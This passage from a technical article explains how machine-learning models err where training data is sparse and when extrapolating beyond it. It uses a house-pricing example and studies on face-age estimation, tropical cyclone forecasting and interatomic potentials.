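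The dependence on density comes from the loss, which counts every example equally. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) note that the analysis for piecewise-constant densities does not extend beyond the circle. They instead give the example at $x_i$ a weight such as $1/(n\,p(x_i))$. The weights cancel the density in the integral that the weighted examples approximate, so the network again learns slow variation before fast variation, as it would from evenly spread data, apart from an error that depends on how good the approximation is. Weighting changes the speed of learning but adds no examples. A house in the town's top size band would count ninety times as much as a small one, and so would the noise in its price.

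### The early-stopping dilemma

Practitioners often stop training before the network has fitted all the noise in its data, but when data density is uneven, there may be no good time to stop. Basri and colleagues illustrate this with a target that combines a slow wave and a fast wave, where the fast wave can stand for noise. The training data is dense in one half of the range and sparse in the other. After 40 epochs the network fitted the slow wave well in the sparse half, but by then it had also learned most of the fast wave in the dense half.

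If the result for the circle carries over to floor area, then after a given number of steps the network has learned waves up to a frequency proportional to the square root of the density. In the town, the density is 90 times as high for houses of 100 square metres as for houses of 300, so the finest detail the network has learned is roughly 9.5 times as wide at 300 as at 100.

A network should smooth over a wider range of house sizes where data is sparse. The best neighbour average reached 25 square metres in either direction at 300 square metres, but only 5 at 100. Training also produces a wider range at 300 than at 100, but it makes the difference too large. If training stops when the level of detail is right for the small houses, the network smooths over about 47 square metres in either direction at 300, nearly twice the best distance. If training continues until the level of detail is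 right for the large houses, the network smooths over only about 2.6 square metres in either direction at 100. It then averages about 47 houses there instead of the best number, 93, which doubles the variance.

The usual stopping rule favours the dense region because it ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and 99 percent of held-out houses from the same town are smaller than 250 square metres. Bachoc and colleagues saw the same effect in a classifier that reached 99 percent overall accuracy after 100 epochs, while the minority class needed 140.

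### How far the kernel theory reaches

The theorems behind these formulas require networks far wider than any in use. For deep networks, the result of Basri and colleagues assumes a width that grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a two-layer network converges as the kernel theory predicts. The theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 million billion neurons for 16 training examples, and at least 10 million billion for 32. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may follow the kernel equation approximately, as those in the small experiments on the circle did, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

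A second limit is that a fixed kernel has fixed features. In a neural network, an input's features are the numbers that the last hidden layer computes, and the output layer usually predicts with a weighted sum of them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that a fixed kernel cannot describe how a network's internal representations change during training. The distinction between fixed and changing features is not entirely sharp. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that in very wide networks each hidden neuron barely changes, while the last hidden layer as a whole still changes substantially.

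There is less theory outside the kernel setting. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) links convergence speed to the smallest distance between any two training inputs, which tends to be larger when the inputs are more evenly spread. This result is about overall training speed and does not show which region the network learns last.

### Features of rare targets

Real networks learn their features from the same uneven gradient, so those features can also favour common cases. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) examined a plain network that estimates age from face photographs, with far more adults than small children in the training data. They sorted the photographs into one-year bins by true age and calculated the mean and variance of every feature in each bin. They compared these statistics with those for age 30, one of the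 most common ages, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

For ages 25 to 35, the features' cosine similarity to those for age 30 was within a few percent of its maximum, as expected for neighbouring ages. But the features for ages 0 to 6 were unexpectedly similar to those for age 30, and age 1 was closer to age 30 than age 17 was. Yang and colleagues conclude that the youngest ages inherit their feature statistics from the ages with the most data. The small number of photographs for the youngest ages cannot easily explain the result, because random error in an average usually lowers its cosine similarity to another average.

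The resemblance matters because the output layer predicts age from the features alone. If a one-year-old and a 30-year-old had identical features, the network would have to predict the same age for both. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector, so the predictions can still differ when the similarity is high. Yang and colleagues responded with feature distribution smoothing, which adjusts the feature statistics for each age using those of neighbouring ages.

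Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Representation for Imbalanced Regression through Geometric Constraints*, saw a similar pattern in a network trained with squared error on aerofoil measurements. In a two-dimensional map of the features, cases with rare targets had collapsed into the area that cases with common targets occupied. They also tested a version of the dataset with an extra sparse stretch in the middle of the target range, so the problem is not confined to extreme values. The evidence is visual, and such maps can distort distances.

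In classification, the optimal solution can itself merge rare classes, so longer training would not separate them. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) describes the known result that, under the standard classification loss, the output weights of all the rare classes become identical once the imbalance exceeds a finite threshold. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together. When one class is common enough, the features of all the other classes merge into a single point.

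Regression networks appear to simplify their features differently. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained networks on six real datasets, including one of 25,000 face photographs labelled by age. In the upper layers, nearly all the variation in the features lay along as many directions as the target has dimensions, which is one for age. The features were also closely aligned with the target, so a rare age can keep its own place on the line instead of merging with other ages. This happened only with enough weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and after the training and test losses had levelled off.

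Rangamani and Unal's result suggests a risk for sparse regions, although they did not study uneven target densities. If the features vary along a single direction and the network places a toddler and a 30-year-old at the same point on it, retraining only the output layer on balanced data cannot separate them. Retraining can stretch or shift the scale, but only earlier layers could supply the information that distinguishes the two faces.

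## What each family of model predicts beyond its data

Every house so far had some similar examples in the training data. Now suppose the agency has to price a house of 400 square metres when the largest in its records has 350. The agency has no similar sales to average, so the predicted price depends on how the model extrapolates, which varies greatly between model families.

To compare the model families, assume that the mean price for a house of a given size is exactly 100 thousand euros plus 2 thousand per square metre, so the mean for the 400-square-metre house is 900 thousand. The ten largest houses on record range from 260 to 350 square metres in steps of 10. A straight line fitted to all 1,000 sales predicts about 900 thousand for the 400-square-metre house, because the true relationship is also straight. If the mean price rose by only 1 thousand per square metre above 200 square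 metres, that prediction would be about 150 thousand too high.

### Trees and neighbour averages

A regression tree divides the inputs into regions $R_m$, called leaves, and predicts the average training target $c_m$ of the leaf that contains the new case:

$$f(x)=\sum_m c_m\,\mathbf 1\{x\in R_m\}$$

The outermost leaf of a regression tree has no upper limit. If it contains the ten largest houses, the tree predicts their average price, about 710 thousand, for a house of 400 square metres and for one of 1,000. Random forests average many trees and boosting adds them up, so both also predict a constant value beyond the last split. A nearest-neighbour average also stays constant beyond the data, because the largest houses on record are the nearest neighbours of any larger house.

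A constant prediction beyond the data is harmless if the target levels off, and it can be useful where an absurdly high prediction would be costly. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) note in *Progression* that insurance and fire-risk models often assume a constant effect above the largest observation. The errors are largest when a trend continues. The tree's prediction is 190 thousand too low at 400 square metres and 390 thousand too low at 500.

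Trees can also fail when every input is within its training range. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 114 mathematical problems into tables whose targets come from exact calculations, such as a price after discount and tax. They trained models on the rows with the lowest targets and tested them on the top 20 percent. In the 100 tables from school-level problems, with 102 training rows each, 96 percent of the test targets were above every training target, but 82 percent of the test rows had all their main inputs within the training range. A high base price and a high tax rate may each be within the training range but together give a total above any in the training data.

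The four tree ensembles had median $R^2$ values between −3.35 and −5.22. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the mean of the test targets. Always predicting the highest training target gave −1.67. The trees did worse because their outer leaves average the highest targets with lower ones.

### Gaussian processes and kernel methods

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw from a prior distribution, which has a mean $m_0$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ that sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Its prediction and the variance it states for the function are

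$$\mu(x)=m_0+k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-m_0),\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_x$$

where $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ those between the training inputs themselves. A common kernel is $s^2\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. Far from the data, $k_x$ is therefore almost zero, the prediction returns to $m_0$ and the variance rises to $s^2$.

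Suppose $\ell=25$ square metres and $m_0$ is the average price in the records, 322 thousand. At 400 square metres, the correlation with the largest recorded house is only 0.14, so the prediction is already falling back towards 322 thousand. At 450, the correlation is 0.0003, and the model predicts practically 322 thousand for a house worth a million. It does worse than the tree because its prediction no longer reflects even the fact that large houses are expensive.

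The stated uncertainty partly makes up for this, because the agency can send any house with a high variance to a human valuer. But the uncertainty has an upper limit. If $s$ is 200 thousand euros, the million-euro price lies 3.4 standard deviations above the prediction, and the price of a larger house would be even further off. The remedy is a better prior mean, such as a straight line for $m_0$, so that the model returns to the line instead of the average.

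Kernel ridge regression makes the same predictions as the corresponding Gaussian process but doesn't estimate their variance. A kernel smoother that averages over all training houses within 25 square metres of the target's size makes no prediction for the 400-square-metre house, because no training house is that close in size.

### Polynomials

A polynomial's highest power dominates far from the data, so its predictions eventually go towards plus or minus infinity. How soon this happens depends on the degree. For example, the polynomial of degree four that passes through the five largest houses, from 310 to 350 square metres, predicts the price at 400 as a weighted sum of their prices, with weights of 70, −315, 540, −420 and 126. Without noise, this prediction would be exactly right. But if the 330-square-metre house had sold for 10,000 euros more, the prediction would rise by 5.4 million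 euros.

Polynomials can extrapolate very well when they have many data points, little noise and the right degree. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a degree-two polynomial had a median $R^2$ of 0.94 on the school-level problems. It answered every test case exactly in the 19 tables whose rule was quadratic, but was right only 9 percent of the time on the 11 tables with a purely multiplicative rule.

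### ReLU networks

Many neural networks use the activation function $\max(0,z)$, called ReLU, in each hidden neuron. With one input and one hidden layer, the prediction is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\,w_jx+b_j)$$

Each neuron bends the curve at one point. Beyond the last bend, every neuron's output is either zero or a straight line, so the sum of the outputs is a straight line too.

That argument doesn't show how far away the last bend is, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the distance usually doesn't matter much. They studied two-layer networks in the infinite-width limit, where the neural tangent kernel describes training. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, which included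 deeper networks of ordinary width, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

ReLU networks therefore continue a straight trend but not most curved ones. In the same experiments, they failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolate even a linear target reliably only if the training data covers every direction from the origin. If large houses in the training data always have more bathrooms, the network may be wrong about a large house with only one, because area and bathrooms never varied separately in that data.

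The straight line's accuracy also depends on how well its slope is estimated near the edge of the data. If the ten largest houses alone determined the slope, with the noise variance of 20,000 used earlier, its standard error would be 1.6 thousand euros per square metre, while the true slope is 2 thousand. At 400 square metres, the prediction would have a standard error of about 155 thousand euros. The tree's total error there is about 195 thousand, so the line is only modestly better.

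Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In tests by Xu and colleagues, networks with tanh, which levels off on both sides, extrapolated tanh functions well but not other functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, although a single GELU neuron goes to zero on one side and rises on the other, which suggests that a whole network would flatten on one side.

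A better choice of inputs can make a curved relationship linear. If prices followed the logarithm of floor area, a ReLU network given the logarithm as its input could continue the trend correctly. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why graph neural networks, which pass information between connected items, can handle larger graphs than those they trained on. When the architecture or inputs already contain an algorithm's non-linear steps, the network only has to learn the linear ones.

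### Deep networks on images and text

If the agency priced houses from photographs, an unusual house would not simply be a larger number on one axis. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that on such high-dimensional inputs, predictions often drift towards one constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction for a model that ignores its input:

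$$c^*=\arg\min_c\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(c,y_i)$$

With squared error, this is the average training target, so these networks would price an unfamiliar villa in the town at around 322 thousand euros.

Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, two of which, a skin-lesion dataset and a set of face photographs, had numeric targets. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. In the regression tests, the networks predicted a standard deviation as well as a mean, so the constant they drifted to included the wide spread of the training targets. On digit images, the predicted spread grew as the test images became less like the training data, so the drift can't be explained by all outputs shrinking.

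Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' later layers. Training examples produce features that lie mostly in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. This leaves the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together come close to the best constant prediction. The researchers also proved that in simplified ReLU classifiers, the signal collapses unless the features stay within a very narrow space.

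This drift is consistent with the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues describe, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues scale an input up without limit along a ray, whereas a noisy or rotated photograph usually has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement. For such photographs, the weakening signal matters more than growth along a ray.

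Drifting to the average is fairly safe when the average is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues built such a case with image classifiers that could abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network that predicts rewards should abstain on unfamiliar images. Theirs abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. For a price or an age, however, the average is most wrong for the cases whose true values are rare, and a user who sees a prediction of 322 thousand has no warning that it may be one of them. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, such as images altered deliberately to fool the network, and they cannot fully explain when it occurs.

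### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a neural network for tables that needs no training on the user's own data. As *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) explains, its developers train it on a large number of synthetic tasks drawn from a prior. For a new table, the weights stay fixed and the network reads the training rows as part of its input. It learns to approximate

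$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

where $D$ is the user's table and $t$ a possible task. The prediction for the large house is therefore an average over the synthetic tasks that fit the records well, and how it continues beyond 350 square metres depends on how those tasks do.

In the TabularMath tests, TabPFN v2.5 did much better than trees and showed that it can follow a trend past the highest training target. Its median $R^2$ on the school-level problems was 0.76, the only positive value among nine tabular methods at that table size. The older TabPFN v2 had −1.34, and RealMLP, a modern network trained separately on each table, had −4.35.

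TabPFN v2.5 seldom finds the rule that generates the targets. When the test required the correct answer to the nearest whole number, it was right on 39.5 percent of randomly chosen rows and 7.8 percent of the rows with the highest targets. Increasing the tables from 128 to 2,048 rows raised accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on the random rows and by 0.4 on the highest. The small tables did contain enough information to do better, since PySR, a program that searches for a formula, answered 76 percent of the high-target cases correctly from them. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that received the rows as text, answered 39 percent correctly, with every answer right in 32 tables and none right in 49. These tables contain no noise, which favours formula search, and many uses don't need an exact answer. A house price a few euros off would be good enough. These results do not cover TabPFN-3.5, which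 was released later.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the outside undetermined

Suppose the agency had infinitely many sales up to 350 square metres and knew the mean price of every such house exactly. Consider the functions

$$f_c(x)=100+2x+c\max(0,\,x-350)$$

The functions for different values of $c$ all agree up to 350 square metres, so they have the same training loss and the same error on any held-out sales from the town. At 400 square metres they predict $900+50c$ thousand euros, which is 900 for $c=0$, 800 for $c=-2$ and 1,400 for $c=10$. Adding one ReLU neuron can turn any of these functions into any other. More data of the same kind, whether used for training or testing, cannot show which function is right above 350 square metres.

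*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures this ambiguity as the largest possible gap, at a distance $\delta$ beyond the data, between two functions from the same class that agree everywhere within the data's range. For straight lines, the ambiguity is zero. For functions whose slope is at most $L$, up or down, it is $2L\delta$, which is 200 thousand euros when $L=2$ and $\delta=50$. For functions that only have to increase, it is infinite. If the function must increase and its slope is also at most $L$, the ambiguity is $L\delta$, and the price at 400 square metres must lie between 800 and 900 thousand euros.

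They also showed the ambiguity on measurements of two air pollutants. They trained networks with three to nine layers to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons, using only the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings. Across ten fits of each network from different random starting points, the predictions were close to one another within that quarter. Beyond it, they spread across the whole range of the plot, and the spread grew with the number of layers.

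### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

The simplest assumption that determines the values beyond the data is that one formula, such as a straight line or a law of physics, holds everywhere. Researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions that still limit what those values can be.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function's derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside. For first derivatives and one input, with data on a range $D$, a prediction above that range must then lie between

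$$\sup_{x_0\in D}\Big[f(x_0)+(x-x_0)\inf_{D}f'\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\inf_{x_0\in D}\Big[f(x_0)+(x-x_0)\sup_{D}f'\Big]$$

If the price rises by 1 to 2 thousand euros per square metre within the records, and a 350-square-metre house costs 650 thousand euros, then extending that rate gives a price of 700 to 750 thousand euros for a 400-square-metre house.

Pfister and Bühlmann's method gives a range instead of a single number, and the range widens with distance from the data. Within the data the two bounds are equal, so the method can extend any existing model without changing its predictions there. Pfister and Bühlmann also prove that the bounds cannot be tighter under their assumption.

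The first-order and second-order assumptions can give different predictions even when the records fit both equally well. Suppose the slope falls steadily from 2.5 thousand per square metre at 50 square metres to 1 thousand at 350. Under the first-order assumption, the slope can't fall any further, so a house of 400 square metres must cost between 50 and 125 thousand more than one of 350. If the slope instead keeps falling at the same rate, as the second-order assumption allows, the increase is 43.75 thousand, which is outside that range.

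Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that noise $\eta$ acts on the input, so that $Y=g(X+\eta)$ for an increasing function $g$. The usual model, $Y=g(X)+\eta$, adds the noise to the output. Suppose buyers pay for usable space, which can differ from the recorded floor area by up to 60 square metres in either direction. A house recorded at 350 square metres but with 400 usable square metres then sells for $g(400)$, so the spread of prices near the edge of the records contains information about larger houses.

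A model of the average price discards this information, so engression fits the whole distribution of prices. It trains a network $g(x,\varepsilon)$ that turns a random number $\varepsilon$ into a simulated price, and minimizes

$$\mathrm E\Big[\,|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big]$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a second random number. The first term pulls simulated prices towards real ones and the second rewards spread among them. The minimum is the true distribution.

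If the noise never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, the data determines $g$ up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$, which is 410 square metres here. This covers the median price of the 400-square-metre house, but the mean also depends on larger usable areas, so some ambiguity remains. For noise spread evenly between −60 and 60 and a slope of at most 2, Shen and Meinshausen's formula puts this ambiguity at about 21 thousand euros, compared with 100 thousand for ordinary regression. More noise of this kind helps, but a lake view that adds a fixed sum to the price gives no information about larger houses. In the researchers' experiment, engression fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic model with ordinary added noise, observed at only two input values.

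Buriticá and Engelke's progression method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations. It converts inputs and targets to a common scale that measures how rare they are, the Laplace scale. A floor area that a share $p$ of houses exceeds becomes $x^*=-\log(2p)$ in the upper half of the data, and prices become $y^*$ in the same way. The assumption is that for large $x^*$ the median price follows a simple law on this scale:

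$$\mathrm{median}(Y^*\mid X^*=x^*)\approx a\,x^*+b\,(x^*)^{\beta},\qquad -1\le a\le 1,\ 0\le\beta<1$$

In practice the method uses $\beta=0$, which gives a straight line. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a house so large that only one in 10,000 is larger has a median price that only one house in 10,000 exceeds. To convert back to square metres and euros, the method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of tails, to the largest observations.

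Buriticá and Engelke prove that, under conditions on the tails, the relative error goes to zero as the data range grows, even some way beyond that range. One condition is that the noise must not have a much heavier tail than the signal. The guarantee covers only relative error, so the error in euros can still grow with the price.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated examples with square-root, quadratic and cubic functions. A random forest stayed constant outside the data. A local linear forest, which fits a line within each neighbourhood, did much better but missed the curvature of the quadratic and cubic functions. Engression and progression both followed the curves, although engression was too flat on the cubic and progression too steep on the quadratic. In another test, with two inputs whose effects add up, progression had the smallest errors under every shift they tried. In their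 simulations, they fitted the tails to the 100 largest observations. In the town, these would be all ten large houses and all 90 medium ones, so the method would rely on the medium houses to price the very large ones.

### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun's convex-hull argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* seems to undermine the idea that models fail in a special way beyond their data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes their view as effectively turning generalization into an extrapolation problem.

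When a model has many inputs, new cases usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data. A point inside the hull must at least lie within the training range of every input. With 1,000 training examples and $d$ independent inputs, a new case does so with probability $(999/1001)^d$, which is 99.8 percent for one input, 13.5 percent for 1,000 and about two in a billion for 10,000. A new image can fall outside the hull because of one slightly unusual pixel that has nothing to do with the target.

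A point outside the hull can therefore still be close to the data in the ways that matter for prediction. When Kang and colleagues tested networks on held-out images from the training distribution, the predictions varied with the image as they should, although by this argument almost all of those images lay outside the hull. The predictions drifted further toward a constant as their small model more easily distinguished the test images from the training images. In Rangamani and Unal's age networks, the upper-layer features varied along a single line, so a new face can easily fall between training faces on that line even if its pixels lie outside the hull.

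Models can sometimes predict new target records too. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that probabilistic AI weather models still outperformed a leading physics-based system for heat beyond local records.

Conversely, a model can fall back on its default well inside the hull. If the agency had sold no houses between 150 and 350 square metres, a house of 250 would still lie in the middle of the hull. But the Gaussian process described above would price it at about 322 thousand euros instead of 600 thousand, because the nearest sales would be 100 square metres away.

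## Experiments that remove or add data in one region

To test whether missing examples cause larger errors in a sparse region, researchers can change only the number of training examples there, retrain the model and score it on the same test cases. Comparing errors in sparse and dense regions cannot establish the cause, because the regions may differ in other ways. Large houses, for example, might also have noisier prices or a more complicated price curve.

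### Changing a group's share of the training data

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) split each of five datasets into two groups and varied one group's share of the training data from zero to 100 percent while keeping the total fixed. Four of the tasks are classification, such as deciding whether a skin lesion is malignant, with older and younger patients as the groups. The fifth is to predict a reader's 1-to-5-star rating of a book from the text of the review, with history and fantasy books as the groups. They scored this task by absolute error, but their model was a logistic regression that treats the five ratings as categories, so the evidence for regression is indirect.

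Another classification task was to decide whether a picture shows something that moves through the air or on land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. The error over the whole population rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training images. Across all five datasets, the errors of individual groups could change considerably while the overall error stayed almost the same.

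Rolf and colleagues then varied the total as well and fitted the error of each group $g$ with the law

$$\text{error}_g\approx\frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}}+\frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}}+c_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the total number, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term falls only when the group gets more examples of its own, the second falls with examples from either group, and $c_g$ is the error that no amount of data removes.

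For animal pictures, $p_g$ is 0.47 and the second term is practically zero. Training on ten times as many animal pictures reduces the removable error by a factor of about 3, while adding vehicle pictures barely reduces it. The neighbour average behaves the same way, since its error depends only on the number of nearby examples.

The book ratings are close to the opposite case, because the model can learn most of what it needs to predict history ratings from fantasy reviews. For history books, $p_g$ is 0.074 and $q_g$ is 0.37. With 25,000 history reviews among 50,000, the fitted law gives 0.012 stars for the first term, 0.114 for the second and 0.41 for the floor. Replacing nine tenths of the history reviews with fantasy reviews would raise the error by about 0.002 stars, while removing nine tenths of all reviews would raise it by about 0.15.

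These exponents are rough, and Rolf and colleagues caution against taking individual values literally. For fantasy books, the fitted $p_g$ is 0.02, so the first term hardly falls and is indistinguishable from a constant floor in the fit.

A simple model shows why the groups can differ so much. Suppose villas have the same price per square metre as other houses but a different base price. A linear model can then learn the price per square metre from all sales and needs villa sales only for the base price. Its squared error for villas is the noise variance times $1+1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of villa sales in the training data, plus a term that shrinks as the total number of sales grows. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also reports that a group's share of the data is crucial in some tasks and irrelevant in others, and predicts when it matters from how well the model's features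 separate the groups.

### Deciding where to collect more data

If all groups share the same exponent $p$, the law also gives the best mix of training data. Write $\gamma_g$ for a group's share of the population. The training share that minimizes the average error over the population is then proportional to

$$(\gamma_g\,a_g)^{1/(p+1)}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, this raises the share of small groups even though the aim is only a low average error. If $p=2/3$, the theoretical rate for one input, and $a_g$ is the same for all three size bands in the town, the best 1,000 records would include about 51 large houses instead of 10, 191 medium ones instead of 90 and 758 small ones instead of 900. This would reduce the removable squared error by two thirds for the large houses and by about 12 percent on average.

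In practice, the constants have to be estimated from a small first sample. Rolf and colleagues tested this on the book reviews, using 2,500 from each genre. They fitted the law, calculated the mix that should minimize the error on the worse-off genre, and drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix. On average, these sets gave a lower worst-genre error than an equal split or the population's mix, and the overall error was no higher. But the recommended mix depended heavily on the first sample. For a new set of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 percent across ten repetitions.

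Adding data from the wrong source can make a model worse. The skin-lesion images came from several medical studies, and the largest, with 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, contained only benign lesions. On images from the other studies, a model trained without that study's images scored 0.905 on a measure of ranking accuracy whose maximum is 1, and a model trained on everything scored 0.890. The law cannot describe this because, under its second term, an extra example never does harm.

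### A weather model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all training data from one region in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. Their model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days.

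The full training set covered the weather from 1979 to 2015. From one copy, Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and, in total, a quarter of the data. From a control copy, they removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

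Networks trained on either the full set or the control set forecast these storms fairly well but underpredicted their strength. Networks trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day, until the real pressure reached 988 hPa. After that, their forecast storms strengthened very slowly, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

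The control set shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the failure, because all three versions were about equally good at predicting global weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

The reduced training set still included storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa. They did not help, probably because they work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from rising moist air, and its winds strengthen steadily as the pressure falls, whereas low pressure at higher latitudes often comes with weak winds. Training examples that match a test case in the most obvious variable can therefore still be of little use.

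Strong storms from another ocean did help. Two further training sets each left out strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Networks trained on these sets predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall in other AI weather models.

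The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme, since training each of its 25 networks took about a week on four graphics processors. Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The study did not retrain the models without strong storms, so it does not show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data. An ordinary random split into training and test data would not show this either, because both parts can contain similarly extreme storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

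Simulation may supply examples that the historical record lacks. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a differentiable weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes that would make the storms extreme. From Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as synthetic training data. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models a more promising source of storms than generative AI, which had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

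### Softening in models of atomic forces

In materials science, researchers can calculate missing training examples as needed. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The forces on the atoms are calculated from how that energy changes as the atoms move. Its training targets come from density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation that the model is meant to replace.

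Early general-purpose potentials learned mostly from calculations that move atoms into a stable arrangement, so nearly all their examples lie close to equilibrium, where forces are small. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three of these models on arrangements far from equilibrium, such as surfaces, crystal defects and atoms moving between sites. The models consistently underpredicted energies and forces. The researchers call this softening, because the material behaves as if weaker springs held its atoms.

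To measure softening, they plotted predicted forces against DFT forces and fitted a line. Without softening, the line's slope would be 1. With each model, the slope was below 1 for more than 90 percent of the 1,000 compounds simulated at 1,000 kelvin. For one lithium compound, the model CHGNet had a slope of 0.859 and a mean absolute force error of 0.190 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å).

Deng and colleagues then multiplied all of CHGNet's predictions by a single number, fitted to one extra high-energy structure of that compound. The slope rose to 0.965, but the mean absolute error fell only 13 percent, to 0.166. Retraining all of the model's parameters with ten extra structures lowered the error to 0.125. Across the 1,000 compounds, they estimate that perfectly correcting the slope alone would remove about 15 percent of the error. One extra structure can remove nearly all of the shared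 bias, but most of the error differs from atom to atom, and reducing it takes more data.

### Datasets with more structures far from equilibrium

Deng and colleagues attributed the softening to the training data, but they also found that the largest of their three models softened least, so model size may have played a part. Researchers later trained the same architectures on different datasets. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials*, introduced MatPES, which contains about 400,000 structures selected from 281 million simulation snapshots. They grouped the snapshots by similarity and sampled from every group, so that common arrangements would not crowd out rare ones. Models trained on MatPES showed little of the softening, although one of the architectures had an older training dataset almost four times as large. Some of the improvement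 may come from MatPES's more accurate and more consistent DFT calculations rather than its coverage.

Meta's OMat24 dataset provides stronger evidence. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes calculations on 118 million structures, many of them far from equilibrium because the researchers displaced the atoms at random or simulated high temperatures. Softening fell sharply or disappeared in several architectures trained on this data. When the researchers continued training these models on near-equilibrium data to match the settings of a popular benchmark, some of the softening returned, so adding data in the dense region made predictions in the sparse region worse.

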